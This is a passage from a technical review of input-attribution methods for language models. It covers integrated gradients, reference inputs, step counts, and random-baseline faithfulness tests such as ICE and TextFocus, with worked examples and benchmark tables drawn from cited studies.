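Even if the uniqueness proof is sound, the choice of axioms is still open to dispute. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

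Implementation invariance also has a drawback. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process, but integrated gradients gives the same attributions for two networks that produce the same outputs through different internal processes. The method describes how the output depends on the input, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out interactions between inputs and the logic the network uses.

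### A worked example

Their example of the plain gradient's failure is a network with one input:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output therefore rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. Suppose the input is 2 and the reference input is 0. The curve is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0 and the only input gets no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1. A language model's output flattens in a similar way when the model gives one answer a probability close to 1.

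As the input goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in output.

A computer cannot calculate the slope at every point, so it samples some. With five equal steps and the slope taken at the end of each, the sampled inputs are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 0.8. This fails the completeness check, because the output rose by 1. Twenty steps give 0.9 and a hundred give 0.98, if the software treats the slope at the corner as 0, as is usual.

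An error of this kind can change a ranking. If a second input *y* contributes 0.9 × *y*, and *y* is 1 with a reference of 0, its attribution is 0.9 for any number of steps because its slope never changes. With five steps, *y* (0.9) wrongly ranks above *x* (0.8). With 20 steps they tie, and with 100 steps *x* correctly ranks above *y*.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking the total every time and adding steps if it is not close enough.

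### The Jacobian Scopes benchmark

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compared integrated gradients with methods that need less computation. It tested them on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of story passages whose last word people can guess only from the wider context. The IWSLT2017 passages came from TED talks, with the German text followed by an English translation, and the models had to predict the end of the translation.

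Each method ranked the tokens by their influence on the final prediction. Liu and colleagues then replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zeros and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct final token fell. They combined the three results into one score. A more negative score means the method found more influential tokens.

For integrated gradients, they used all-zero embeddings as the reference input and 20 steps, taking the slope at the end of each step as in the worked example. The closest competing method was input-times-gradient, which multiplies slopes by embedding numbers, as Feng and colleagues did. The other three methods are their own "scopes", which, like input-times-gradient, need only one forward and one backward pass. Semantic Scope measures the size of the gradient for the correct token's score. Temperature Scope does the same for the model's confidence,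 and Fisher Scope does so for the direction of change that would most alter the next-token probabilities as a whole.

Each cell shows the score on LAMBADA, then the score on translation.

| Model | Random | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.26 / −0.30 | −1.19 / −1.04 | −1.28 / −1.04 | −1.30 / −1.06 | −1.32 / −1.09 | −1.32 / −1.08 |
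| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 / −0.25 | −1.71 / −1.36 | −1.72 / −1.35 | −1.68 / −1.24 | −1.86 / −1.38 | −1.77 / −1.38 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 / −0.41 | −0.69 / −0.87 | −1.56 / −1.36 | −1.64 / −1.30 | −1.66 / −1.29 | −1.67 / −1.39 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.23 / −0.19 | −0.69 / −0.61 | −1.12 / −0.77 | −1.16 / −0.78 | −1.17 / −0.76 | −1.17 / −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 / −0.20 | −1.39 / −1.12 | −1.39 / −1.11 | −1.34 / −1.01 | −1.55 / −1.20 | −1.41 / −1.15 |
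| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 / −0.18 | −1.50 / −1.34 | −1.70 / −1.17 | −1.78 / −1.06 | −1.78 / −0.99 | −1.81 / −1.20 |

Integrated gradients beat random removal in every test, so its scores do contain information about what these models use. But on Llama-3.2 3B and LAMBADA it scored −0.69 (lower is better), against −1.12 for input-times-gradient and −0.23 for random removal. Its advantage over random removal was therefore about half that of input-times-gradient, which takes less compute. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, integrated gradients was clearly worse than input-times-gradient on six and within 0.01 of it on five. It was clearly better only on translation with Gemma-3 4B, where it had the best score of any method, −1.34.

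Liu and colleagues were promoting their own methods, and they compared the best of their three scopes with the better of two rival methods. A scope did significantly better on 10 of the 12 combinations, although often by a small margin. The comparison between integrated gradients and input-times-gradient is less likely to be biased, since neither method is theirs.

They scored each token by the length (L2 norm) of its attribution vector instead of the sum of its attributions, which limits how far the result generalises. If a token's attributions are +0.3 and −0.3, they add up to 0, but the vector's length is 0.42. A length also has no sign, so a token that made the correct word less likely could rank near the top, and zeroing it would help the model. They scored input-times-gradient the same way, which keeps the comparison fair, but ordinary signed scores might have done better or worse.

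They then repeated the benchmark with each model's padding token, a filler used to make texts equally long, in place of zeros. Integrated gradients still did worse than input-times-gradient on the four Llama combinations, by 0.19 to 0.55. On the other eight, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. Integrated gradients lost its one clear lead, on translation with Gemma-3 4B, where it scored −0.42 and input-times-gradient scored −0.43. Its largest deficit, 0.87 on LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, also nearly disappeared.

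Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma-3's unusual mix of short-range and long-range attention layers may explain why integrated gradients did so well on that one combination. Judging by the padding results, how the tokens were removed matters at least as much. If anything, zeroing should favour integrated gradients, whose scores measure influence relative to zero embeddings.

Evidence from larger models is similar, though less direct. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used attributions to choose which steps to delete from long chains of thought about mathematics problems. They looked for the smallest set of steps from which the model still reached the right answer. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the plain gradient left 27.8% of the steps they started from, input-times-gradient 29.2% and integrated gradients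 26.1%. They judged the improvement from integrated gradients too small to justify the much greater computation, and used the plain gradient from then on. They used only five integration steps, so a finer approximation might have improved the result more.

### Points on the path that match no text

A model learns during training to process the embeddings of real tokens. The point halfway between the embedding of "superb" and a list of zeros usually isn't the embedding of any token. Integrated gradients also shrinks every token at once. Near the start of the path, all nine tokens of the film review are close to zero, so the model receives an input that no typed text could produce. Hase and colleagues found the same problem with ablation, but here it is part of the explanation method itself.

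Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along the path when Llama-3.2 1B predicts the word "liberal" in a sentence that mentions Columbia. At the real input, the gradient was concentrated mainly on "Columbia". About 1% of the way along the path, it was concentrated almost entirely on the earliest tokens, which the researchers attributed to attention sinks. These gradients were also large, so they strongly affected the average. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the highest value. The resulting explanation favoured early tokens and obscured "Columbia".

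This is a single example, and preferring "Columbia" depends partly on what seems plausible. The benchmark's 20 steps also began at 5% of the path, so the extreme point at 1% did not contribute to its scores. Still, the account fits the poor results on Llama.

#### Discretized integrated gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to fix the method by using a path that passes close to real words. Their formula multiplies the slope at each point by the distance to the next point and adds up the results, so the steps need not be equal or lie on a straight line. Each number in the embedding may only move towards its reference value.

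To find the next point, the algorithm picks an anchor from the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It keeps each anchor coordinate that lies between those of the current word and the reference. It replaces the others with the current word's coordinate, moved a small step towards the reference. Suppose "good" has the embedding (0.80, 0.40), the reference is (0, 0) and the anchor is "fine" at (0.30, 0.45). The 0.30 lies between 0.80 and 0, so it stays. The 0.45 is further from the reference than 0.40, so with 10 steps the algorithm uses 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36 instead. The new point (0.30, 0.36) is 0.09 from a real word, whereas the midpoint of the straight path, (0.40, 0.20), is 0.27 from the nearest one.

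Sanyal and Ren tested two ways of choosing anchors on three BERT-type models and three film-review datasets. They report that the new method beat integrated gradients and other gradient methods on eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on IMDb reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.107 to 0.221 with the better of the two ways, and for DistilBERT on short review sentences it rose from 0.248 to 0.310.

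Being closer to real words does not guarantee a better explanation, though. For RoBERTa on IMDb, the same way of choosing anchors cut the average distance from 0.708 to 0.484, yet comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.198. This is probably because the method moves each word separately, so points that are each close to a real word can still form a sentence that makes no sense. All three models were encoder classifiers, so these results are weak evidence about decoder-only models, where attention sinks on early tokens are a particular problem.

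#### Sequential integrated gradients

Sequential integrated gradients moves one token at a time. To score "superb", it moves only that token along a path and holds the other eight at their real embeddings, then repeats this for the next token. The model's input is therefore always a mostly intact review. The moving token still passes through points that match no token, and the amount of computation grows with the length of the text. Twenty steps for each of nine tokens take 180 gradient calculations instead of 20.

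Completeness then applies to each word separately. The signed scores for "superb" must add up to the difference between the output for the full review and the output when only "superb" is replaced by its reference. But one extra forward pass measures that difference without gradients. The path adds information only if analysts want to know how the difference divides among the numbers in a word's embedding, or if they rank words by the norm of their scores instead of the sum.

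### The choice of reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a reference input that contains no signal and that the model scores near zero. A black image meets these conditions for many image classifiers. For text they recommend all-zero embeddings, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings close to zero. They concede that zeros are not a valid input to a text model. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) called the choice of reference an open question.

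The choice of reference can change which input appears more important. For example, if a model adds two inputs with values of 1.0 and 0.8, and the reference for both is 0, their attributions are 1.0 and 0.8. With references of 0.6 and 0, the attributions become 0.4 and 0.8, which reverses their order. The model and inputs are the same in both cases, but the second set of attributions explains the change in output from a different starting point.

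*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a language model, using attributions to explain how uncertain the model was about a multiple-choice answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one invented medical question, a test result that distinguished between two possible diagnoses took up eight of the 205 tokens. When the attributions were averaged over 128 other questions used as reference inputs, those eight tokens received 2.07% of the total attribution, and the highest of them ranked 44th. When the reference was the same question without the test result, they received 52.59%, and the highest ranked first.

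Any token with the same embedding in both prompts scores exactly zero, so the second reference eliminated most of the competing tokens. This result therefore does not show that the second reference is better at finding evidence. The model also may not have relied on the test result, because the order in which the invented questions mentioned the tests also revealed the answer. The first explanation concerns why uncertainty differs between this question and a typical one, while the second concerns what changes when someone adds the test result.

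Integrated gradients compares the two prompts position by position, so they need the same number of tokens, and Achara and colleagues had to realign the shorter one. With the original prompts, adding the test result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. Measured against the realigned prompt, adding it raised uncertainty by 0.003. The attributions added up to almost exactly 0.003, so they passed the completeness check even though they didn't explain the original drop of 0.479. This mistake is easy to catch by running the reference prompt through the model before and after realignment and comparing the outputs.

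Averaging over many reference inputs avoids relying on a single arbitrary one. Achara and colleagues did this for 100 medical exam questions on each of two models, using Expected Gradients, a variant that randomly samples both the reference inputs and the points along the path. Zeroing the top-ranked token changed the model's uncertainty more than zeroing a random token did, by 0.038 on SmolLM3-3B and 0.045 on Llama-2-7B. These differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1.

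### The number of steps

Recent studies have used between five and 2,048 steps. Achara and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on four invented cases by computing Expected Gradients with different numbers of samples. They checked whether the tokens stayed in the same order and whether the scores added up correctly, with a tolerance of 0.01 for the typical error in the total.

| Reference input | Rank correlation between smaller and larger samples (median) | Error in the total (median) |
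|---|---|---|
| Other questions | 0.995 | 0.065 |
| Same question without the test result | 1.000 | 0.014 |
| All-zero embeddings | 0.984 | 0.643 |

The token ranking hardly changed, but the totals were wrong in every row. With all-zero embeddings, the most common baseline for language models, the typical error was more than half of the scale. A rough calculation may therefore be enough to identify the highest-ranked words, but not to report that a word "contributed 0.45". Two rough calculations can also agree with each other and still differ from the exact ranking, and these results cover only four cases on one model.

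Achara and colleagues fixed the totals by switching to ordinary integrated gradients with many more points and more precise arithmetic, which reduced the largest error for the same-question references to about 0.00001. For one case, they also refined the calculation with 128 other questions as references, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the five hardest. That single explanation took 73,216 gradient calculations.

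On this evidence, the choice of reference input affects the ranking of words much more than the number of steps does. The completeness check can show that the calculation uses too few steps, but not that the path runs through meaningless inputs or that the reference input doesn't suit the question being asked.

### From one text to many

The scores for one text are local, but analysts can look for patterns across many texts. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. They found that it used sensible cues, such as "how many" and "total number" for questions that need a number, but also treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A developer could test this by changing the name in a batch of questions and counting how many predictions change.

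Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, averaged attributions on a much larger scale. They used integrated gradients, with 20 steps and an all-zero embedding baseline, to measure which earlier words mattered when models of 1 to 7 billion parameters predicted the next word in a 5,176-word chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The important words clustered at the end of the preceding text, with a second cluster at its beginning. As a check, they replaced the highest-scoring words with random ones, and this hurt the models' predictions far more than replacing randomly chosen words.

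The two clusters appeared in most models, on a second collection of stories and with other attribution methods. Since input-times-gradient also found the cluster at the beginning, the path from zero cannot be the only cause of that cluster. But some patterns depended on the method. For Mamba-1.4B, a model without attention, integrated gradients showed no clear cluster at the beginning, while two other methods did. For Llama-3.2 1B, integrated gradients showed important words at several distances from the end, in a wave-like pattern. The waves disappeared when Proietti and colleagues used shorter texts, the other stories, or SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the attributions.

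They conclude that the waves reflect this particular text and unstable gradients, not a lasting feature of the model. The SmoothGrad result is hard to interpret on its own because they also reduced the number of steps from 20 to five. The results from the shorter texts and the second collection are better evidence. If they had used only one method on one book, they might have reported the waves as a property of Llama.

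Averages can also hide how a model uses a word. If "superb" scores +0.45 in sincere reviews and −0.35 in equally common sarcastic ones, its average is +0.05 and it looks unimportant. Averaging absolute values would avoid the cancellation, but would no longer show which way the word pushes the prediction.

### Running time

Liu and colleagues timed one translation example on an Nvidia RTX A4000 graphics card. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027, so a one-pass gradient attribution took about 0.1 seconds. They did not time integrated gradients but estimated that 20 steps would need roughly 20 times the computation. That would take about 1.9 seconds if the steps ran one after another.

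Huang and Chan also found that integrated gradients took about 20 times as long as a one-pass gradient method, though the times themselves are not directly comparable because they used a larger model and different texts.

At 0.096 seconds per step, 300 steps would take about 29 seconds, and the 73,216 gradient calculations behind Achara and colleagues' most careful explanation would take nearly two hours. Running several steps in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. The added computation does not affect task performance.

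## Attention and gradients against randomly chosen words

Comparing an explanation method with randomly chosen words is fair only if both keep the same amount of text. In the older form of the embedding test, Huang and Chan found that random scores reached a sufficiency of 0.132 on IMDb reviews, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients (higher is better). But the random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18.

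In ICE, Basu and Chakraborty compared the words selected by attention and by gradients with random sets of the same number of words, on seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged attention over all heads and layers. Their gradient method differed from integrated gradients (IG), which they left out for models of 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory. The ICE results for language models are therefore not evidence for or against IG.

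### How ICE scores an explanation

An explanation first ranks the tokens of a text. ICE keeps the top 20%, deletes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the prediction survives:

retained share = (score with only the chosen words − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive". With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72. With an empty text, it is 0.50, which is the model's baseline. The retained share is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. Without subtracting the baseline, it would be 0.92, because both scores would include the 0.50 that the model gives an empty text.

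ICE then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. If the two adjectives beat 46 of them, the win rate is 92%. Basu and Chakraborty averaged such rates over 500 texts per dataset. They call an explanation method faithful above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and "anti-faithful" below 50%. The test measures only sufficiency, because it never removes the chosen words to see whether the prediction gets worse.

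Comparing an explanation with random sets can reverse the verdict on it. In a separate experiment on written reasoning, which used reasoning steps instead of words as units, Basu and Chakraborty compared their win rate with the usual comprehensiveness score over 120 combinations of model, task and measure. The two disagreed on comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those the usual score was favourable while the win rate was not. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film-review sentences, comprehensiveness was 0.86, yet the chosen steps beat random ones only 20% of the time. The exact share of disagreements depends on the thresholds for a favourable result (here 0.5 for comprehensiveness and 55% for the win rate), but the two would still disagree in a case like this one under most thresholds.

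### Deleting words or replacing them

Basu and Chakraborty ran each test in two ways. Deletion closes the gaps left by the removed tokens, so the example becomes "gorgeous seductive". Replacement, which they call retrieval infill, fills the gaps with tokens from other texts, as in "gorgeous a seductive an". This preserves the length of the text but not its meaning. With replacement, the score in the example falls to 0.61, the retained share to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

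The table shows attention's win rate in per cent, first with deletion and then with replacement. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, e-SNLI of sentence pairs, and AG News of news items sorted by topic.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
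| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral (7B) | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

In the extreme case, Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention wins 86.4% of comparisons with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, while gradients win 83.7% and 83.4%. The two methods therefore appear about equal when words are only deleted, but when words are only replaced, gradients appear faithful and attention appears worse than chance.

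That 44-point gap is unusual. The two figures are within 10 points of each other in 24 of the 28 cells, and the four larger gaps are all for Llama models. Still, changing the ablation moves five cells across the 55% line between near-random and weakly faithful, so about one in six verdicts depends on which ablation is used.

Neither deletion nor replacement is neutral, because deletion breaks the grammar and replacement can introduce words that suggest a different label. Basu and Chakraborty filtered out such words but found that their filter contained no topic words for AG News. In a check of 490 examples, 3.7% contained a suspect token, and the win rates for these did not differ significantly from the rest.

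They also tried mask symbols on GPT-2, using 100 SST-2 sentences. Attention's win rate was 59.8% when they deleted tokens and 12.9% when they replaced them with an unknown-word symbol. They discarded masking for such models because it produced degenerate outputs. That is reasonable, but it means the table reports only the two ablations they chose to keep.

They advise reporting both and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty. Agreement is better evidence than a single test, but it is weaker than they suggest because both ablations discard 80% of the text and may share whatever distortion that causes. To show that agreement can be trusted, they point to two configurations where attention or gradients are "genuinely" faithful, but they call them faithful because of the same high win rates.

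### Are some explanations worse than chance?

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations anti-faithful and warn that they mislead users.

The results under this label vary widely. Only two of the 18 were below 40%: gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%) and for DeepSeek on AG News (39.1%). Gradients for LFM2 on AG News won 49.6%, almost exactly chance. Basu and Chakraborty give 95% confidence intervals for five of their results, and the widest extends 5.5 points either way. If that margin applied to all 18, only nine would be reliably below 50%. Even if every method chose words at random, one or two of the 56 combinations would fall that low by luck.

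ICE also counts a tie as a loss, so a random choice wins less than 50% of the time on very short texts. If a method keeps one word out of five, a fifth of the random sets will consist of the same word, and the expected win rate for guessing is 40%. The effect nearly disappears once a sentence has 20 tokens, but some of the SST-2 texts are short phrases.

In one clear failure, Llama-3.1's gradient for "gorgeous, witty, seductive" was highest for "a". Keeping "a" preserves none of the praise, while a random set of words sometimes includes an adjective, so the gradient's choice did worse in every comparison. Four such examples are weak evidence of how common the fault is. Across SST-2 as a whole, Llama-3.1's gradients did better than random sets in 46.0% of comparisons and were only 0.15 standard deviations below the average random set.

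A method can also have a low win rate when it correctly identifies words the model used. Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. In the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", they might correctly pick out "thin" as a word the model took into account. But "thin" counts against "positive", so keeping it would lower the score, and the method would lose to random words.

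### Prompts, length and language

The worst English result, for GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI, also depends on the wording of the prompt. Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 several wordings of each task. On e-SNLI, gradients beat randomly chosen words in 14.7% of comparisons under the standard prompt, 24.0% under a second and 68.6% under a third. GPT-2's accuracy on this three-way task was 31% to 34%, no better than guessing, so the clearest example of an explanation worse than chance comes from a model that could not do the task.

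The other datasets show similar swings:

| Task and prompt | GPT-2's accuracy | Attention's win rate | Gradients' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, standard | 52% | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| SST-2, minimal | 59% | 43.4% | 55.2% |
| SST-2, quoted text | 74% | 60.3% | 50.3% |
| IMDb, rating | 2% | 34.8% | 33.2% |
| IMDb, yes or no | 20% | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| AG News, minimal | 65% | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| AG News, question | 73% | 58.9% | 47.3% |

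An accuracy of 2% on a task with two labels suggests that GPT-2 seldom gave a usable answer. Low accuracy does not invalidate a faithfulness test, since wrong answers need explaining too, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, but it does make these swings a poor guide to models that can follow the prompt. Even so, an attribution describes a model under one prompt, so a developer who rewrites the prompt should test the explanations again.

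Text length has a more consistent effect. With deletion, attention beat gradients for all seven models on SST-2, by 57% to 47% on average. On IMDb, the average gap was about half as large, and both methods did better. This is likely partly because a fifth of a 300-token review is 60 tokens, enough to preserve several opinions, while a fifth of a 20-token sentence is only four tokens.

The share of words kept matters for the same reason. Huang and Chan found that most attribution methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text is kept. They could not tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods had ranked the top words in the wrong order. Either way, ICE tests these methods where they are weakest, because it keeps only 20% of the words. When Basu and Chakraborty raised the share to 50%, attention's win rate for LFM2 on French reviews rose from 64.0% to 79.1%,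 but the win rate for GPT-2's gradients on German fell from 46.2% to 42.0%.

In six other languages the win rates varied even more. With deletion, attention won 82.7% of comparisons for Qwen on German, 80.8% for Llama-3.1 on French and 15.8% for GPT-2 on French. Mistral's attention won 72.6% on Arabic, compared with 39.9% for its gradients. How a model splits words into tokens does not explain the pattern. GPT-2 breaks Hindi into about eight times as many tokens as English, yet its attention won 65.4% of comparisons on Hindi.

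These figures can't be used to rank languages, because each language had its own dataset. Basu and Chakraborty therefore machine-translated 200 English SST-2 examples. GPT-2's win rate on French was 15.8% on the native reviews and 37.6% on the translations, while on German it was 52.4% and 34.1%. The lowest figure, 15.8%, may also be unreliable, because GPT-2's attention on French had a 49.0% win rate at the same 20% setting in their experiment on the share of words kept.

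### Random words and human rationales

The correlation between ICE's win rates and human rationales on e-SNLI may be near zero partly because the win rates are mostly noise, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Of the three models Basu and Chakraborty used to measure the correlation, GPT-2 performed at chance on this dataset, and DeepSeek and Mistral had gradient win rates of 55.2% and 50.7%, close to chance.

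Random words are also a useful check on plausibility. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) compared attention, IG and Shapley values on two small transformers, BERT and BART. A Shapley value is the average effect of adding a word to all possible selections of the other words. They used SNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of claims and evidence. People had marked the decisive words in both datasets.

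On SNLI with BERT, agreement with the human markings was 77.6% for attention and 70.7% for IG, compared with 76.3% for random words. Across the 12 combinations of method, model and dataset, single-word explanations beat random words only twice, both times with attention on SNLI.

Sun and colleagues also scored explanations made of phrase pairs, with one phrase from each part of the input, such as a phrase in the claim and the matching phrase in the evidence. These agreed better with people than single words did, but they were usually less comprehensive, meaning they were worse at isolating what the prediction depended on, because a coherent phrase includes words the model doesn't need. They were also the most helpful to a second model that learned to predict the first one's answers, improving its F1 by up to 7.9 points.

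### Where integrated gradients comes in

Basu and Chakraborty tested IG on BERT, along with LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words and fits a linear formula to the results. The table shows how much of the prediction remained with only the chosen words, so higher values are better.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | IG | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.398 | 0.394 | 0.492 | 0.617 |
| IMDb | 0.385 | 0.519 | 0.149 | 0.182 |
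| e-SNLI | 0.352 | 0.383 | 0.406 | 0.450 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.068 |

IG beat attention and the plain gradient on the two datasets of short texts, but on IMDb it came last, slightly behind LIME and far behind the other two. It did not significantly beat random words on any individual text in the five datasets. Basu and Chakraborty nevertheless describe IG's results on encoders as strong.

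That last finding is weaker evidence against the explanation methods than it seems. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/101. The correction for testing 500 texts at once counts a value that small as significant only if about 50 texts have one. An explanation method could therefore beat all 100 random sets on 40 texts and still have a significance rate of zero.

IG can be tested on some larger models despite its memory demands. Huang and Chan ran it with 16 steps on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using one 48-gigabyte graphics card. In their comparison, which keeps the amount of remaining text equal, both attention and IG beat random scores on sufficiency for all 10 combinations of model and dataset. On comprehensiveness, attention beat random scores for seven combinations and IG for five. Attention scored higher than IG on 11 of the 20 results, so neither has a clear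 lead.

These results disagree with the averages in *Grad-ELLM*, where the same two researchers found that random scores beat raw attention on both measures for both models. The two sets of figures come from closely related tests, so the disagreement is another reason to distrust a ranking based on one version of one test.

Results on smaller models do not give a consistent order either. Sun and colleagues masked the chosen words and counted changed labels, with random sets as a control. All three kinds of single-word explanation beat random words on comprehensiveness. Attention did best on BERT and Shapley values did best on BART, with IG behind in both cases, but there was no consistent order on sufficiency. Their attention scores came from one selected head in the last layer, whereas ICE averaged every head, so the two studies used the same name for somewhat different methods.

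In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) compared explanations of models that classify short newsgroup texts by topic. With BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.89 for Shapley values, 0.69 for LIME, 0.44 for raw attention and 0.22 for IG. With RoBERTa, a similar encoder, IG scored slightly higher than attention (0.22 against 0.20), and Shapley values again scored by far the highest. These figures come from fewer than 90 texts per model, with no comparison against randomly chosen words. The test removes words, which favours Shapley values and LIME because they measure importance the same way.

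### A test without ablation

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, joined several texts into a mosaic, half of them from one class and half from others, rather than removing any text. If the class to explain is "positive", evidence for it should lie in the positive reviews and evidence against it in the negative ones. They used only texts that the model had classified correctly when given each one separately, to make it more likely that the model had found the evidence.

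The score is the share of the total attribution that falls in the right sentence, after dividing each sentence's scores by its length. Suppose a mosaic joins a positive and a negative sentence. After that division, the positive sentence has +0.6 and −0.1, and the negative one has +0.1 and −0.4. The +0.6 and −0.4 are in the right sentences, which makes 1.0 out of a total of 1.2, so the score is 0.83. Random attributions score about 0.5.

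Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods, not including attention, on small DistilBERT classifiers.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, and gradient times embedding | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

IG used an unknown-word token as its reference input, with steps added until the completeness error was below 1%. It also did well with other special tokens as the reference. On a model with random parameters, IG scored 0.51, so its high scores depended on what the classifiers had learned rather than on the layout of the mosaics.

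The test has two weaknesses. A positive review may contain criticism, and two or four reviews together are an unfamiliar input for a classifier trained on single reviews. Mariotti and colleagues found that the ranking of words within a sentence stayed largely the same when they repeated the sentence at different places in a mosaic, which partly addresses the second weakness.

The larger limitation is that TextFocus rewards correct signs. In a mosaic of one positive and one negative review of equal length, a method that gave "superb" and "dull" +0.5 each would score 0.5, the same as chance, even though it had found both decisive words. This may explain why IG looks so much better here than in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which ranked tokens by the size of their attributions and ignored the sign. In that benchmark, gradient times embedding usually matched or beat IG. Liu and colleagues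 also tested decoder-only models, unlike the classifiers here, so the sign may not be the whole reason. The case for IG is stronger when a user wants to know which way each word pushed the prediction than when they only need a list of words that mattered.

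## Asking a model which words mattered

Using attention weights or gradients requires access to a model's internals. People without that access can still ask the model to list the words that mattered. Fayyaz and colleagues compared these lists with attention and gradients, and concluded that the lists were less faithful. Their results support this for gradients, but much less clearly for attention.

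### How the comparison worked

They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral. They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo for word lists, but measured only how well those lists agreed with human rationales. The datasets were e-SNLI, FEVER (for fact-checking) and MedicalBios, a set of just over 100 short biographies that the model sorts into five medical occupations.

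One e-SNLI pair reads "Two racers race on motorcycles" and "Two people are racing cars". Suppose the model labels it a contradiction. In a separate prompt, Fayyaz and colleagues would then show the model the pair with that label and ask for the two most important words, because annotators marked two ("motorcycles" and "cars"). For attention and gradients, they scored how much each input token contributed to the label and took the top two. They then masked the words each method had chosen and measured how often the model's label changed.

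They chose attribution methods that run efficiently on large models, and did not test integrated gradients (IG). The closest method they tried was input-times-gradient, but Liu and colleagues found large differences between the two on some models, so we can't infer much about IG from these results.

The wording of the request also matters. The e-SNLI prompt calls for the words most relevant to the relationship between the two sentences, not the words that influenced the model's answer. A model can respond well without any information about its own computation.

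### When masking every word changes nothing

Before fine-tuning, the three open models labelled 31% to 38% of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, about the same as random guessing. Llama-2 and Llama-3 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs. Masking every word of both sentences changed none of the labels predicted by Llama-2 and Mistral.

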